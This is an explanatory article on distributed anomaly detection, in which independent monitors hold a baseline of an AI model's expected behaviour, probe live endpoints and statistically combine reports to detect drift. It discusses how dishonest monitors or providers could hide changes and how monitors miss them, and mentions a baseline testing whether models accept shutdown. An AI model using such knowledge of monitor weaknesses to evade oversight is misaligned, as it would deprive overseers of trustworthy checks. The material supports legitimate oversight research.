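# Distributed anomaly detection by independent monitors that hold copies of an AI model's expected behaviour

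## What does it mean for many monitors to hold copies of a model's expected behaviour?

In distributed anomaly detection for AI models, several parties each keep a record of how a model should behave, test the live model against it, and combine their findings to decide whether the model has changed. The parties may be auditors, public authorities, companies that build on the model, or other programs. They do not need to trust one another fully or have access to the model's inner workings.

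Monitoring is needed because most customers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hold no copy of the model they use. A provider runs the model on its own computers, and customers send requests to an *endpoint*, the address through which a user or monitor reaches a deployed model. The customer names a model in the request and receives an answer, but doesn't see what happens in between.

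### Why a user cannot see a change

The provider runs more than the model behind that address. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a provider can make after release into layers. The provider can retrain the model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers) or store them at lower precision to save money. Without changing the weights, it can also rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every user's text), tighten a safety filter, or send some requests to a different model. The chatbot and the programming interface may also differ, even though they share a name.

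A model's name is weak evidence of what is running. The name deepseek-chat, for example, referred to ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer versioned names, and seven publish numerical safety results, but none lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation. Such a check is technically possible, because the hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, which an evaluator can check again later.

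*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how an audit can become outdated within a year. In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the access route that the audit used. The remaining model was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different. Its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. The direction of the bias was the same, but the figure a regulator would have relied on was out of date, and nothing in the model's responses indicated the change.

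Asking the provider or the model whether the model has changed does not help much. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details and two did not reply. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that a model's description of itself comes from the same parameters that may have changed, so a user cannot rely on asking the model either.

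### The baseline and its holders

Outside monitors therefore need a record, made beforehand, of how the model is expected to behave. This record, called a *baseline*, contains chosen inputs and the outputs, or output frequencies, they should produce. Frequencies matter because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same question in different ways. A useful entry is more likely to be a frequency, such as "refuses requests of this class one time in ten", than a single correct reply.

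Existing baselines vary a good deal. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) store 50 answers to each of five very short prompts, then later compare three new answers per prompt with the stored ones. Kaplan records conduct instead. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and each reply is classed as acceptance, conditional acceptance or refusal. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, compares its own official endpoint with those of other firms that serve its openly published models. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the differences the company found as widespread.

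The baseline must also specify the test conditions. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers barely differed from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the difference grew steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. Two monitors using different settings could both correctly report opposite findings about the same model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cites a similar lesson from earlier testing exercises: "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

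A baseline records a model's expected behaviour, which is what the model did, or what its maker said it would do, when someone wrote the record. That behaviour may not be good. *Drift* is any departure from the baseline, sudden or gradual, deliberate or accidental, so it includes repairs and improvements. A change is *authorised* if the operator has announced it and the monitors should replace their baseline. Probe results alone cannot show whether a change is authorised.

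A *monitor* is a person, organisation, program or AI agent that holds a copy of the baseline and tests the live model against it. Many parties have a reason to become one. Developers want to avoid sudden faults in their products, researchers want to repeat their experiments, and regulators tend to assess a model once and assume that the same model stays in service. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) names state regulators, consulting firms and groups of users as possible auditors, and hospitals and employers as holders of realistic test cases. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, could run the tests unattended on any other model its work depends on. Contracts may hinder this testing, though. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking outright or forbid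 competitive uses in terms broad enough to discourage it.

Biswas and colleagues argue that a central collector is a single point of trust and of failure. Organisations in different jurisdictions may also not agree on who the collector should be. Keeping many copies is less simple than keeping one central record, but it prevents any single holder from quietly changing the record of expected behaviour that everyone else uses.

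### A round of monitoring

Each monitor sends *probes* (individual test requests) to the endpoint, classifies the answers, and compares the result with its baseline. It then reports to the other monitors or to a coordinator. The report can be a verdict (drift or no drift) or the counts behind it, which carry more information. A *combining rule* turns the separate reports into one verdict, and someone acts on it.

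AUDITOPUS, an auditing method by Biswas and colleagues, illustrates the middle steps, although it measures fairness rather than drift. In every round, each auditor sends a fixed number of queries to the model. It passes on only four numbers: how many queries concerned each of two demographic groups, and how many in each group received a positive decision. The queries, which might contain patient records or job applications, never leave the auditor. Each auditor adds up the counts it has received, computes the gap between the two groups' rates of positive decisions, and checks whether the gap is within a set tolerance. Monitors tracking refusals would each need to pass on only two numbers, the probes sent and the refusals received.

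The response to a detected change can be mild or drastic. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a public tracker with an automatic router. For new requests, the router ranks models with an open alarm below all models without one, but never removes them. Abraham and Bucknall propose legally requiring a provider to repeat the full evaluation of a model if its refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly. A test that uses few resources can also simply trigger one that uses more.

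### False alarms, power and delay

Because a model's answers vary by chance, every monitor will sometimes be wrong. The *false alarm rate* is how often a test reports drift when there is none. Even a test with a 1% false alarm rate would report drift about 88 times a year if it ran every hour on an unchanged model. To measure how much apparent drift is noise, Kaplan compares two independent samples of the same model, where the true difference is zero.

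*Power* is the probability that a test reports drift when there is drift. It depends on the size of the change, because large changes are easier to detect than small ones. The tracker run by AI Stupid Level includes an hourly check for sudden collapses. When its operators replayed old data with an artificial fall in score from 100 to 50, the check detected the fall all 22 times. It would miss a decline of two points, because it raises an alarm only when the score falls by 12 or more. A report of "no change" therefore means little unless the reader knows how large a change the test could have missed, and Kaplan requires every such result to state that figure.

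*Detection delay* is the time from the start of the drift to the alarm. In the replayed collapses, the median delay was four hours. The same tracker uses a slower test for gradual decline, which accumulates evidence from daily scores and takes days to confirm a shift. Lowering that test's alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

For a group, all of these quantities depend on both the individual tests and the rule for combining their results. If any one of 25 monitors can trigger the group's alarm, the group has 25 chances per round to raise a false alarm. If all 25 must agree, one monitor's missed detection is enough to prevent the group's alarm.

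### The running example

Suppose a model refuses 10% of a fixed class of requests, such as questions about dangerous household chemicals, and after an unannounced drift it refuses 12%. A service that receives a million such requests would now turn away 20,000 more of them. Suppose also that K = 25 monitors with identical baselines watch the model, and that each sends n = 200 probes of this class per round.

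Each monitor should record about 20 refusals in its 200 probes before the drift and about 24 after it. Across all 5,000 probes, the expected count rises from 500 to 600. Actual counts vary around these values, so a count of 24 from one monitor is not enough to show whether the model has changed or the increase is due to chance.

In this case, the change to the model is small. All 25 monitors are honest and probe the changed model, but each collects only a little evidence of the change.

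A large change that reaches only a few monitors looks different. A provider may send only part of its traffic to an altered model, or a fault may affect only some of its servers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite one such incident at Anthropic, in which errors affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. An *affected monitor* is an honest monitor whose probes encounter the changed behaviour, and B is the number of affected monitors. If the refusal rate jumps for three of the 25 monitors, those three have strong evidence of a change, while the other 22 truthfully report no change.

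In the remaining case, false reports hide the change. A *corrupted monitor* is one whose reports an attacker chooses, and M is the number of corrupted monitors. Biswas and colleagues suggest that in a fairness audit these might be employees or contractors of the provider, paid affiliates, or people who gain from the discrimination. False reports can also raise an alarm about a model that has not changed, which a competitor might want.

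A combining rule that suits one of these cases can fail in another. Adding up all the counts uses all the evidence about the small change, but it dilutes the large change that only three monitors saw, and it lets a dishonest monitor shift the total by reporting large false counts. Discarding reports that differ from the majority limits the dishonest monitor's influence, but it may also discard reports from the three honest monitors that saw the large change. Biswas and colleagues similarly found that such rules exclude honest auditors whose test cases are unusual.

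### Whether such a system exists

There appears to be no documented deployed system in which independent parties hold copies of one baseline, probe a live model in rounds and reach a joint verdict on drift that dishonest members cannot easily overturn. Several systems have some of these parts. AI Stupid Level stores test results, probes models regularly and takes automatic action, but it has a single operator. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents an open-source test that lets any developer measure against the same standard. Pooling the developers' results would be a further step.

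Bittensor, a network that pays computer operators for AI services, combines many judgements in daily use. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains that validators score the operators' servers and that the network takes the median score, weighted by each validator's stake (its holdings in the network). The network cuts any score above the median down to it, so that a dishonest minority cannot inflate the rewards of its own servers. However, the scores are used to divide up payments, and they are the validators' own estimates of value, not comparisons with an agreed record of behaviour. AUDITOPUS comes closest in its handling of false reports, but its designers have tested it only in experiments, and it estimates how fair a model is, not whether the model has changed.

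Claims about such a group of monitors have to draw on separate bodies of research. Research on model-change detection shows what one observer can learn from an endpoint. Work on collaborative audits covers how parties who may lie exchange counts. The statistics of detection with many sensors is older and more general, but much of it concerns physical instruments, which err differently from language models. A conclusion that combines this research is an inference, not a result measured on a group of monitors in operation.

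## How does a single monitor tell that the model has changed?

A single monitor compares the answers stored in its baseline with those it has just collected. Both sets vary by chance, so the monitor has to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. It computes one number from the two sets, the test statistic, and then calculates the *p-value*, which is how often an unchanged model would give a value at least as large. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 1% has a false alarm rate of 1%.

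The main methods differ in what they record from each answer. A benchmark records only whether the answer was right. Other methods record the text, the model's probabilities for the first word, or which of two almost equally likely first words the model chose. What a method records largely determines how small a change the monitor can detect and how much the test costs.

### Repeated benchmark scores

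The most familiar approach is to run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, at regular intervals and watch the score. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tested a version of this method against their own. They took 100 abstract algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, asked the model each one ten times, and averaged the change in accuracy over the questions. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an hourly test would cost $332 a year per endpoint. A project called daily-bench ran a broader benchmark on five models four times a day, at $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

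A score is easy to interpret, because a model that gets fewer algebra questions right has become worse at algebra. But a score leaves out a great deal. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that audits based on scores usually check only the model's most likely answer, whereas users often receive answers drawn at random from several likely ones. Two models with the same poor score can also fail in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B as served by the company Perplexity and a heavily compressed copy of the same model each solved fewer than a tenth of a set of coding tasks, but Perplexity's version returned incorrect code while the compressed copy returned nonsense.

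The refusal rate in the running example is one such score. It classifies each answer as a refusal or not, so its meaning is clear, but a monitor needs many probes to measure it precisely.

### Comparing sampled text

Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing uses the whole text of each answer. The monitor chooses about 25 prompts and draws ten answers to each from a trusted reference and ten from the endpoint. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The monitor then tests whether answers from different sources are less similar than answers from the same source.

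The measure of this is the *Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, or MMD. Let sim(a, b) be a measure of similarity between two answers to the same prompt. If a and a′ are random answers from the reference, and b and b′ are random answers from the endpoint, then

MMD = average sim(a, a′) + average sim(b, b′) − 2 × average sim(a, b).

If the two sources are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or word fragment). They call this a Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ.

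For example, if the reference gives one-word answers, refusing 10% of the time and otherwise complying, two of its answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two answers from an endpoint that refuses 12% of the time match with probability 0.7888, and an answer from each source matches with probability 0.804. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.7888 − 2 × 0.804 = 0.0008, which is hard to detect among the chance variation of a few hundred answers. The method works better on longer answers, where a change to the weights alters many positions at once.

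To find the p-value, the monitor can pool the answers from both sources, shuffle them into two new groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ by as much as the real ones. In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with compressed weights or a statistical watermark in their text. It also detected a change more than half the time when a model had been briefly fine-tuned (trained further) on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much worse at distinguishing models with 16-bit weights from those with 32-bit weights.

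Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Because running these models at 16-bit precision is common and accepted, they compared each endpoint with two references, one at each precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as another company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was.

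Later results are less favourable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, replaced smaller models with compressed versions and found that the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than chance. They also measured large MMD values between copies of the same model, even with a reputable provider. The 77.4% figure therefore depends on the models and the kinds of change simulated, and isn't a reliable estimate of how a monitor will perform in general.

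### Tracking log probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the text. These carry far more information than the single token the model picks. For example, a monitor can see a rise in one token's probability from 10% to 12% directly in the log probabilities, but would need hundreds of answers to infer it from text alone.

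The values fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, so a monitor cannot simply check whether they are identical. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues treat them as random measurements:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" ten times, asking for one token of output, and store the log probabilities returned. Do the same again later.
2. Where a token is missing from one of the returned lists, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
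3. Average each token's log probability within each set of ten, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
4. Average these differences over all tokens to get the test statistic.
5. Shuffle the 20 responses into two groups many times and recompute the statistic. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one.

A one-letter prompt is enough because most modifications change weights throughout the model, which affects its response to almost any input. The longest prompt tested, at 33 tokens, improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

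The TinyChange benchmark compares how well methods detect small changes. It takes an open model and produces 58 altered versions by fine-tuning it on between 1 and 512 examples, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. Accuracy is measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the test statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Log probability tracking scored 0.915 over five models, and hourly tests cost $0.14 a year. It could reliably detect the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra benchmark could reliably detect deletions only when at least one weight in 16 was removed, and Model Equality Testing only when at least half were.

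When the same researchers monitored the 189 commercial endpoints described earlier, they used a stricter rule because they had no confirmed record of when changes had happened. They compared each day's values with the previous day's and reported a change only if the difference was both large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. The strict rule probably missed smaller changes, so 37 is more likely an undercount than an overcount.

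The method's main weakness is that it depends on what the provider allows. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many providers' models, returned log probabilities. A provider can also withdraw access later. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which blocks the one-token version of the test there.

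### Border inputs

B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, recovers much of this sensitivity from text alone. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first output token.

The reason they work lies in how a model picks a token. The model gives each token a score, and a setting called temperature determines how strongly the choice favours the highest score. When only two tokens matter, and the first has a lead of g over the second, the model picks the first with probability

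p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature. With an exact tie, g is zero and the model picks each token half the time at any temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the weights gives the first token a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is practically invisible. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and one of the two answers all but disappears.

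Without a tie, a low temperature hides small changes. If the first token leads by 1, the model picks it almost every time at a temperature of 0.001, and raising the lead to 1.01 makes no visible difference. The signal's strength relative to sampling noise is proportional to p(1 − p)/T². As the temperature approaches zero, this quantity grows without limit for a tie and shrinks to zero otherwise. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove the same result for any number of tied tokens and almost any direction of change in the weights.

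Border inputs are common in practice because computers round the scores, and small fluctuations in the calculation tip near-ties one way or the other. Among real numbers, exact ties should almost never occur. To find border inputs, the monitor sends very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps any that produce more than one answer. The researchers found at least one for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Border inputs for one model are almost useless for another, so a monitor must search again when it replaces its baseline after an update. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that avoids this search by using one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints.

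The basic test is simple. The monitor lists the different tokens it saw in its stored answers and those it saw in its new answers, and reports a change if either list contains a token that the other lacks. Suppose t tokens are tied, and the monitor has r stored answers and s new ones. An unchanged model causes a false alarm only if one of the samples happens to miss a tied token, and the probability of this is at most

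t(1 − 1/t)^r + t(1 − 1/t)^s.

Let t₁ and t₂ be the numbers of tied tokens before and after the model changes, and let c be the number of tokens that are tied both before and after. The probability of missing the change is at most (c/t₁)^r × (c/t₂)^s.

In the typical case, two tokens are equally likely before the change and the model returns only one of them afterwards. With 50 stored answers, the probability of missing the change is then at most one in 2⁵⁰. False alarms are a bigger problem. With three new answers, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times with probability 1/4, which the basic test would wrongly report as a change. Ten new answers reduce this probability to about 0.2%. Since the researchers collect only three new answers per prompt, they average the difference in token frequencies over their five prompts instead of reacting to any single missing token.

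The B3IT scores come from an extended version of TinyChange with nine models and smaller alterations, so the scores in the two halves of this table are not directly comparable. All costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Needs log probabilities | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First TinyChange, five models* | | | |
| Algebra benchmark | No | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | No | 0.670 | $146 |
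| Log probability tracking | Yes | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| *Extended TinyChange, nine models* | | | |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, small budget | No | 0.61 | about $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, large budget | No | 0.88 | $67 |
| B3IT | No | 0.90 | $2.20 |

B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning on one example. The researchers also used it to test 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. Eight endpoints showed a lasting change, meaning that their answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog, after redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one. Two others may be connected with a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model. At the prices of these endpoints,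 hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

A monitor can therefore watch for changes almost continuously. However, an alarm from B3IT or log probability tracking does not show what changed. A single step of fine-tuning may have no effect that a user would notice, and a border input does not show how often the model refuses questions about household chemicals. Some models also reason before they answer, and if the provider hides that reasoning, the monitor cannot observe the first token.

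### Harmless differences that look like drift

More sensitive tests raise more false alarms, because a model's output can vary even when the model hasn't changed. A provider's servers process users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round at each step, a different order gives slightly different scores for the possible next tokens. If the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

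Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much serving software alone can change a model's results. They ran the same weights on six software packages, with the same hardware, prompts and settings, one request at a time. In most cases the benchmark scores differed by a few percentage points or less. In the worst case, a small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 78.5% of school mathematics problems on one package and 61.9% on another. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) varied by 8.9 points. Some of the variation came from rounding, and some came from differing default settings, which a careful operator could correct.

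A monitor can flag a model as changed when only its settings differ. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. The monitor asks five simple questions, such as a request to pick a number from a list, 50 times each. It compares the frequencies of the answers with stored ones and combines the five p-values so that one strong result can stand out. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048, and the test clearly separated the claimed model from the substitute in almost all of the 240 pairings tried. The researchers then kept each model and changed only its settings. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits, but the other three models often failed under some of these changes. After moderate changes, such as an instruction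 to answer in lower case, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of audits.

Whether these failures are false alarms depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. An alarm caused by a new system prompt is false for a customer who suspects a relay of selling a cheaper model, but it may be correct for a monitor that tracks behaviour, because a new system prompt can change what users receive. A baseline therefore has to specify which variations count as normal, as well as the normal outputs.

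### Testing against a range of legitimate configurations

The two references that Gao and colleagues used for Llama were a first step in this direction. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, with a test to detect providers that secretly answer a small share of requests with a cheaper model. To run the test, the monitor needs its own copy of the claimed model's weights, but it needs only text from the endpoint. Estimating the size of the share is a separate problem.

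For each answer, the monitor uses its copy of the model to calculate how much more surprising the text is than what that model would typically write, measured in standard deviations. An ordinary answer scores near zero. The monitor then finds the single temperature that centres the whole batch's scores on zero. This removes most of the effect of unknown settings, because a change of settings shifts all the scores together, whereas a substitute model contributes a few answers that remain surprising at any temperature. Finally, the monitor counts the answers that score above 3.

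To set the alarm threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations with different temperatures, precisions, default prompts and repetition penalties. For each configuration, they found the count that honest batches exceed only 5% of the time, and they used the highest count as the threshold. If the scores followed a perfect bell curve, fewer than one answer in 200 would score above 3. The actual thresholds were between five and eight, higher than a bell curve would imply, because they allow for legitimate variation.

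They tested the method on 26 honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. To simulate dishonest endpoints, they built batches of 200 answers in which each answer had a 10% chance of coming from another, similar model. They also ran Model Equality Testing and the Rank-based Uniformity Test (RUT), with thresholds set over the same range of configurations. RUT ranks each answer from the endpoint among about 100 answers from a local copy of the model (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

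| Model and type of request | Power of API-TAIL | Highest false alarm rate on an honest endpoint | Power of the two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 33% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Qwen, long answers | 69% | 0.2% | Not tested |
| Gemma, short answers | 89% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gemma, long answers | 100% | 6.9% | Not tested |

The rival tests scored their zeros after Mei and colleagues adapted both to a budget of 200 requests, which left Model Equality Testing with two answers per prompt instead of its usual ten. A separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt also gave a power of zero, even when a quarter of the answers came from another model. This is probably because a threshold high enough to cover every legitimate configuration also covers the average effect of a few substituted answers.

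In long answers, API-TAIL almost never detected a switch to the previous version of Qwen served from its developer's own platform, however many requests it used. To set a reliable threshold, a monitor also needs to know how honest providers run the model. When the researchers left repetition and similar penalties off the list of legitimate configurations, the false alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27%.

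### What one monitor can conclude in the running example

In the running example, the refusal rate rises from 10% to 12%, and one monitor sends n = 200 probes. This calculation assumes that the monitor knows the baseline rate of 10% exactly and that harmless variation is zero. Before the drift, the number of refusals has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 4.24. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at 29.9 refusals.

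After the drift, the mean is 24 and the standard deviation is 4.60. The threshold is now 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the monitor's power, the chance that the count exceeds the threshold, is only about 10%. Refusals come in whole numbers, so the exact power depends on the cutoff. An alarm at 31 refusals has a power of 8% and a false alarm rate just under 1%, while an alarm at 30 has a power of 12% and a false alarm rate of 1.6%. The drift would have to raise the refusal rate to about 19% for the monitor to detect it nine times out of ten.

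Both assumptions make the monitor's task easier. If its baseline rate comes from only 200 earlier probes, that estimate is uncertain too, and the power falls to about 6%. A larger baseline solves this problem, and the monitor has to collect it only once. Harmless variation is harder to deal with. If legitimate configurations can produce any refusal rate up to 11%, the threshold has to rise to about 32 refusals, and the power falls below 4%. If they can produce 12%, no number of probes will distinguish drift from normal operation. Pape and colleagues found an 8.9-point range in jailbreak vulnerability, which suggests that this could happen when a provider changes its serving software.

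If there were no harmless variation, the monitor could detect the drift more reliably by using more probes. It would need about 1,200 for a 50% chance of detection and about 3,100 for a 90% chance. At 200 probes per round, 3,100 probes would take 16 rounds.

A monitor that tests repeatedly does not need to fix the number of rounds in advance. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a running statistic that triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* accumulates evidence this way with *e-values*, which are scores that average at most 1 while the model is unchanged. If the monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a new e-value each round, the probability that the score ever reaches 100 on an unchanged model is at most 1%, however often the monitor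 checks. In the running example, if the e-values are designed for exactly this drift and the score is 1 when the drift begins, the alarm would come after about 11 rounds on average. At one round a day, the model would refuse the extra requests for about a week and a half before the alarm.

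## When can a group detect a drift too small for any one monitor?

A single monitor needs about 3,100 probes, or 16 rounds, to detect the rise in refusals from 10% to 12% nine times out of ten. Sixteen monitors send that many probes in one round, so if they combine their results well, they can detect the drift in the first round, when each alone would usually miss it.

The calculations below assume that the monitors are honest, that they all encounter the same change, and that their random errors are independent. The last assumption may not hold in practice.

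### Why pooling reduces noise

Suppose that chance makes each monitor's refusal count vary with a standard deviation of σ, and that the drift raises the average count by Δ. When K monitors add up their counts, the total rises by KΔ on average. The chance variation in the total grows more slowly, because high counts from some monitors partly cancel low counts from others. For independent counts the variances add, so the total has a variance of Kσ² and a standard deviation of √K × σ. The size of the drift relative to the noise is therefore

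KΔ / (√K × σ) = √K × (Δ/σ).

Adding up the counts from 25 monitors makes the drift five times larger relative to the standard deviation. For one monitor, the drift adds four refusals to a count with a standard deviation of 4.24, a ratio of 0.94. For the group, it adds 100 refusals to a total with a standard deviation of 21.2, a ratio of 4.7.

If the group raises an alarm when the total reaches 551 refusals in 5,000 probes, its false alarm rate is 0.9% and it detects the drift 98.5% of the time, compared with 8% for one monitor. The group can also detect smaller drifts, with a 90% chance of detecting a rise of 1.6 points to a refusal rate of 11.6%. One monitor has that chance only when the rate reaches 19%. To halve the smallest rise it can detect this reliably, the group would have to grow to 100 monitors.

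Monitors that hold copies of one baseline share any error in it, and pooling their results does not reduce that error. If the 10% baseline came from 5,000 earlier probes, the 25 monitors' chance of detecting the drift would fall to about 80%. If it came from only 200, the chance would be about 8%, however many monitors joined. Harmless variation limits detection in a similar way. If legitimate configurations can produce refusal rates up to 11%, the group has to raise its threshold to 603 refusals, and it detects the drift a little less than half the time.

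### Pooled counts, votes and single alarms

Monitors may report only a verdict, either to keep their results private or because a verdict is simpler to act on. The group then counts the verdicts as votes, but a monitor that recorded 22 refusals and one that recorded 40 may cast the same vote.

How much the group loses depends on the *local threshold*, the number of refusals at which a monitor votes for drift. The table gives exact binomial results for the running example. Each group rule keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1%. Some rates are well below 1% because refusals and votes come in whole numbers.

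| Rule | Local threshold, out of 200 | Group alarm | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 31 | None | 1.0% | 8% |
| Pooled counts | None | 551 refusals in total | 0.9% | 98.5% |
| Votes, best threshold | 22 | 15 votes | 1.0% | 90% |
| Simple majority | 23 | 13 votes | 0.7% | 89% |
| Votes, lone monitor's threshold | 31 | 3 votes | 0.2% | 34% |
| All must agree | 17 | 25 votes | 0.3% | 31% |
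| Any monitor can raise the alarm | 36 | 1 vote | 1.0% | 19% |

Voting works well if each monitor votes for drift on weak evidence. The best local threshold is 22, halfway between the average count before the drift (20) and after it (24). A monitor using this threshold would vote for drift in 35% of rounds on an unchanged model, so its vote would be useless on its own. But across the group, the expected number of votes rises from 8.8 to 17.5 after the drift, and requiring 15 votes separates the two cases well. For small changes, a vote with a threshold near the middle keeps about 64% of the information in the count, so voting monitors need roughly 1.6 times as many probes as monitors that pool their counts.

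Monitors that keep the threshold they would use alone do much worse. At 31 refusals, only about two of the 25 would report the drift in a typical round, and an observer might conclude that the other 23 had found nothing. Reviewers of scientific studies make the same mistake when they count how many studies found a statistically significant effect. The textbook section *Why vote-counting is bad* shows that the error can go in either direction. In one example, two small studies with 50 participants between them find an effect and a third with 550 finds almost none, yet the count favours the effect by two to one. Monitors that send different numbers of probes would have the same problem if their votes counted equally. Pooling their counts instead gives each probe equal weight.

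If any one monitor can raise the alarm, leaving the local threshold at 31 refusals would give the group a false alarm in 21% of rounds. To bring that down to 1%, each monitor must keep its own false alarm rate to about 0.04%, which raises the threshold to 36. The drift produces a count that high at any one monitor less than 1% of the time. If all 25 monitors must agree, the threshold falls to 17, which is below the average count for an unchanged model.

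### Drift spread over many possible outputs

A refusal test has two outcomes and looks for a change in a known direction. Many baselines record more than two outcomes, such as which number a model picks from a list, and a drift could make some outcomes more frequent and others less. Statisticians call the general problem *identity testing*. The tester draws samples from an unknown distribution and decides whether it equals a known reference or differs from it by at least ε, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outputs. In the running example, ε is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04.

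Most of the theory deals with *uniformity testing*, in which the reference gives all d possible outputs the same probability. It also applies to other fixed references, because each member of a group can use private random choices to convert its own samples so that the reference becomes uniform, as Fischer, Meir and Oshman (2018) note in *Distributed Uniformity Testing*. Roughly, the tester divides each output into equally likely slots. If the baseline has 10% refusals, refusals go into one slot and each other answer goes at random into one of nine others. An unchanged model fills all ten slots equally often. After the drift, the refusal slot receives 12% of the answers and each of the others about 9.8%, so the absolute differences still add up to 0.04.

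A uniform distribution over many outputs produces few repeats. In m samples there are about m²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/d. According to Fischer and colleagues, a distribution that differs from uniform by ε has a matching probability above (1 + ε²)/d. The drift therefore adds about ε²m²/2d matches, against chance variation of about m/√(2d). The extra matches stand out once m reaches the order of

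√d / ε².

No single tester can do better than this by more than a constant factor. Paninski's 2008 test, which achieves it when samples are few compared with d, uses the same idea in reverse. *As Easy as ABC* (2021) explains that the test counts the outputs that appear exactly once. *Differentially Private Testing of Identity and Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2017) gives the expected number for a uniform distribution as m(1 − 1/d)^(m−1). With 1,000 possible outputs and 100 samples, about 90.6 outputs should appear once. If the model stopped using half of the outputs and used the rest equally, the expected number would fall to 82.0 whichever half it dropped, so the tester doesn't need to know which.

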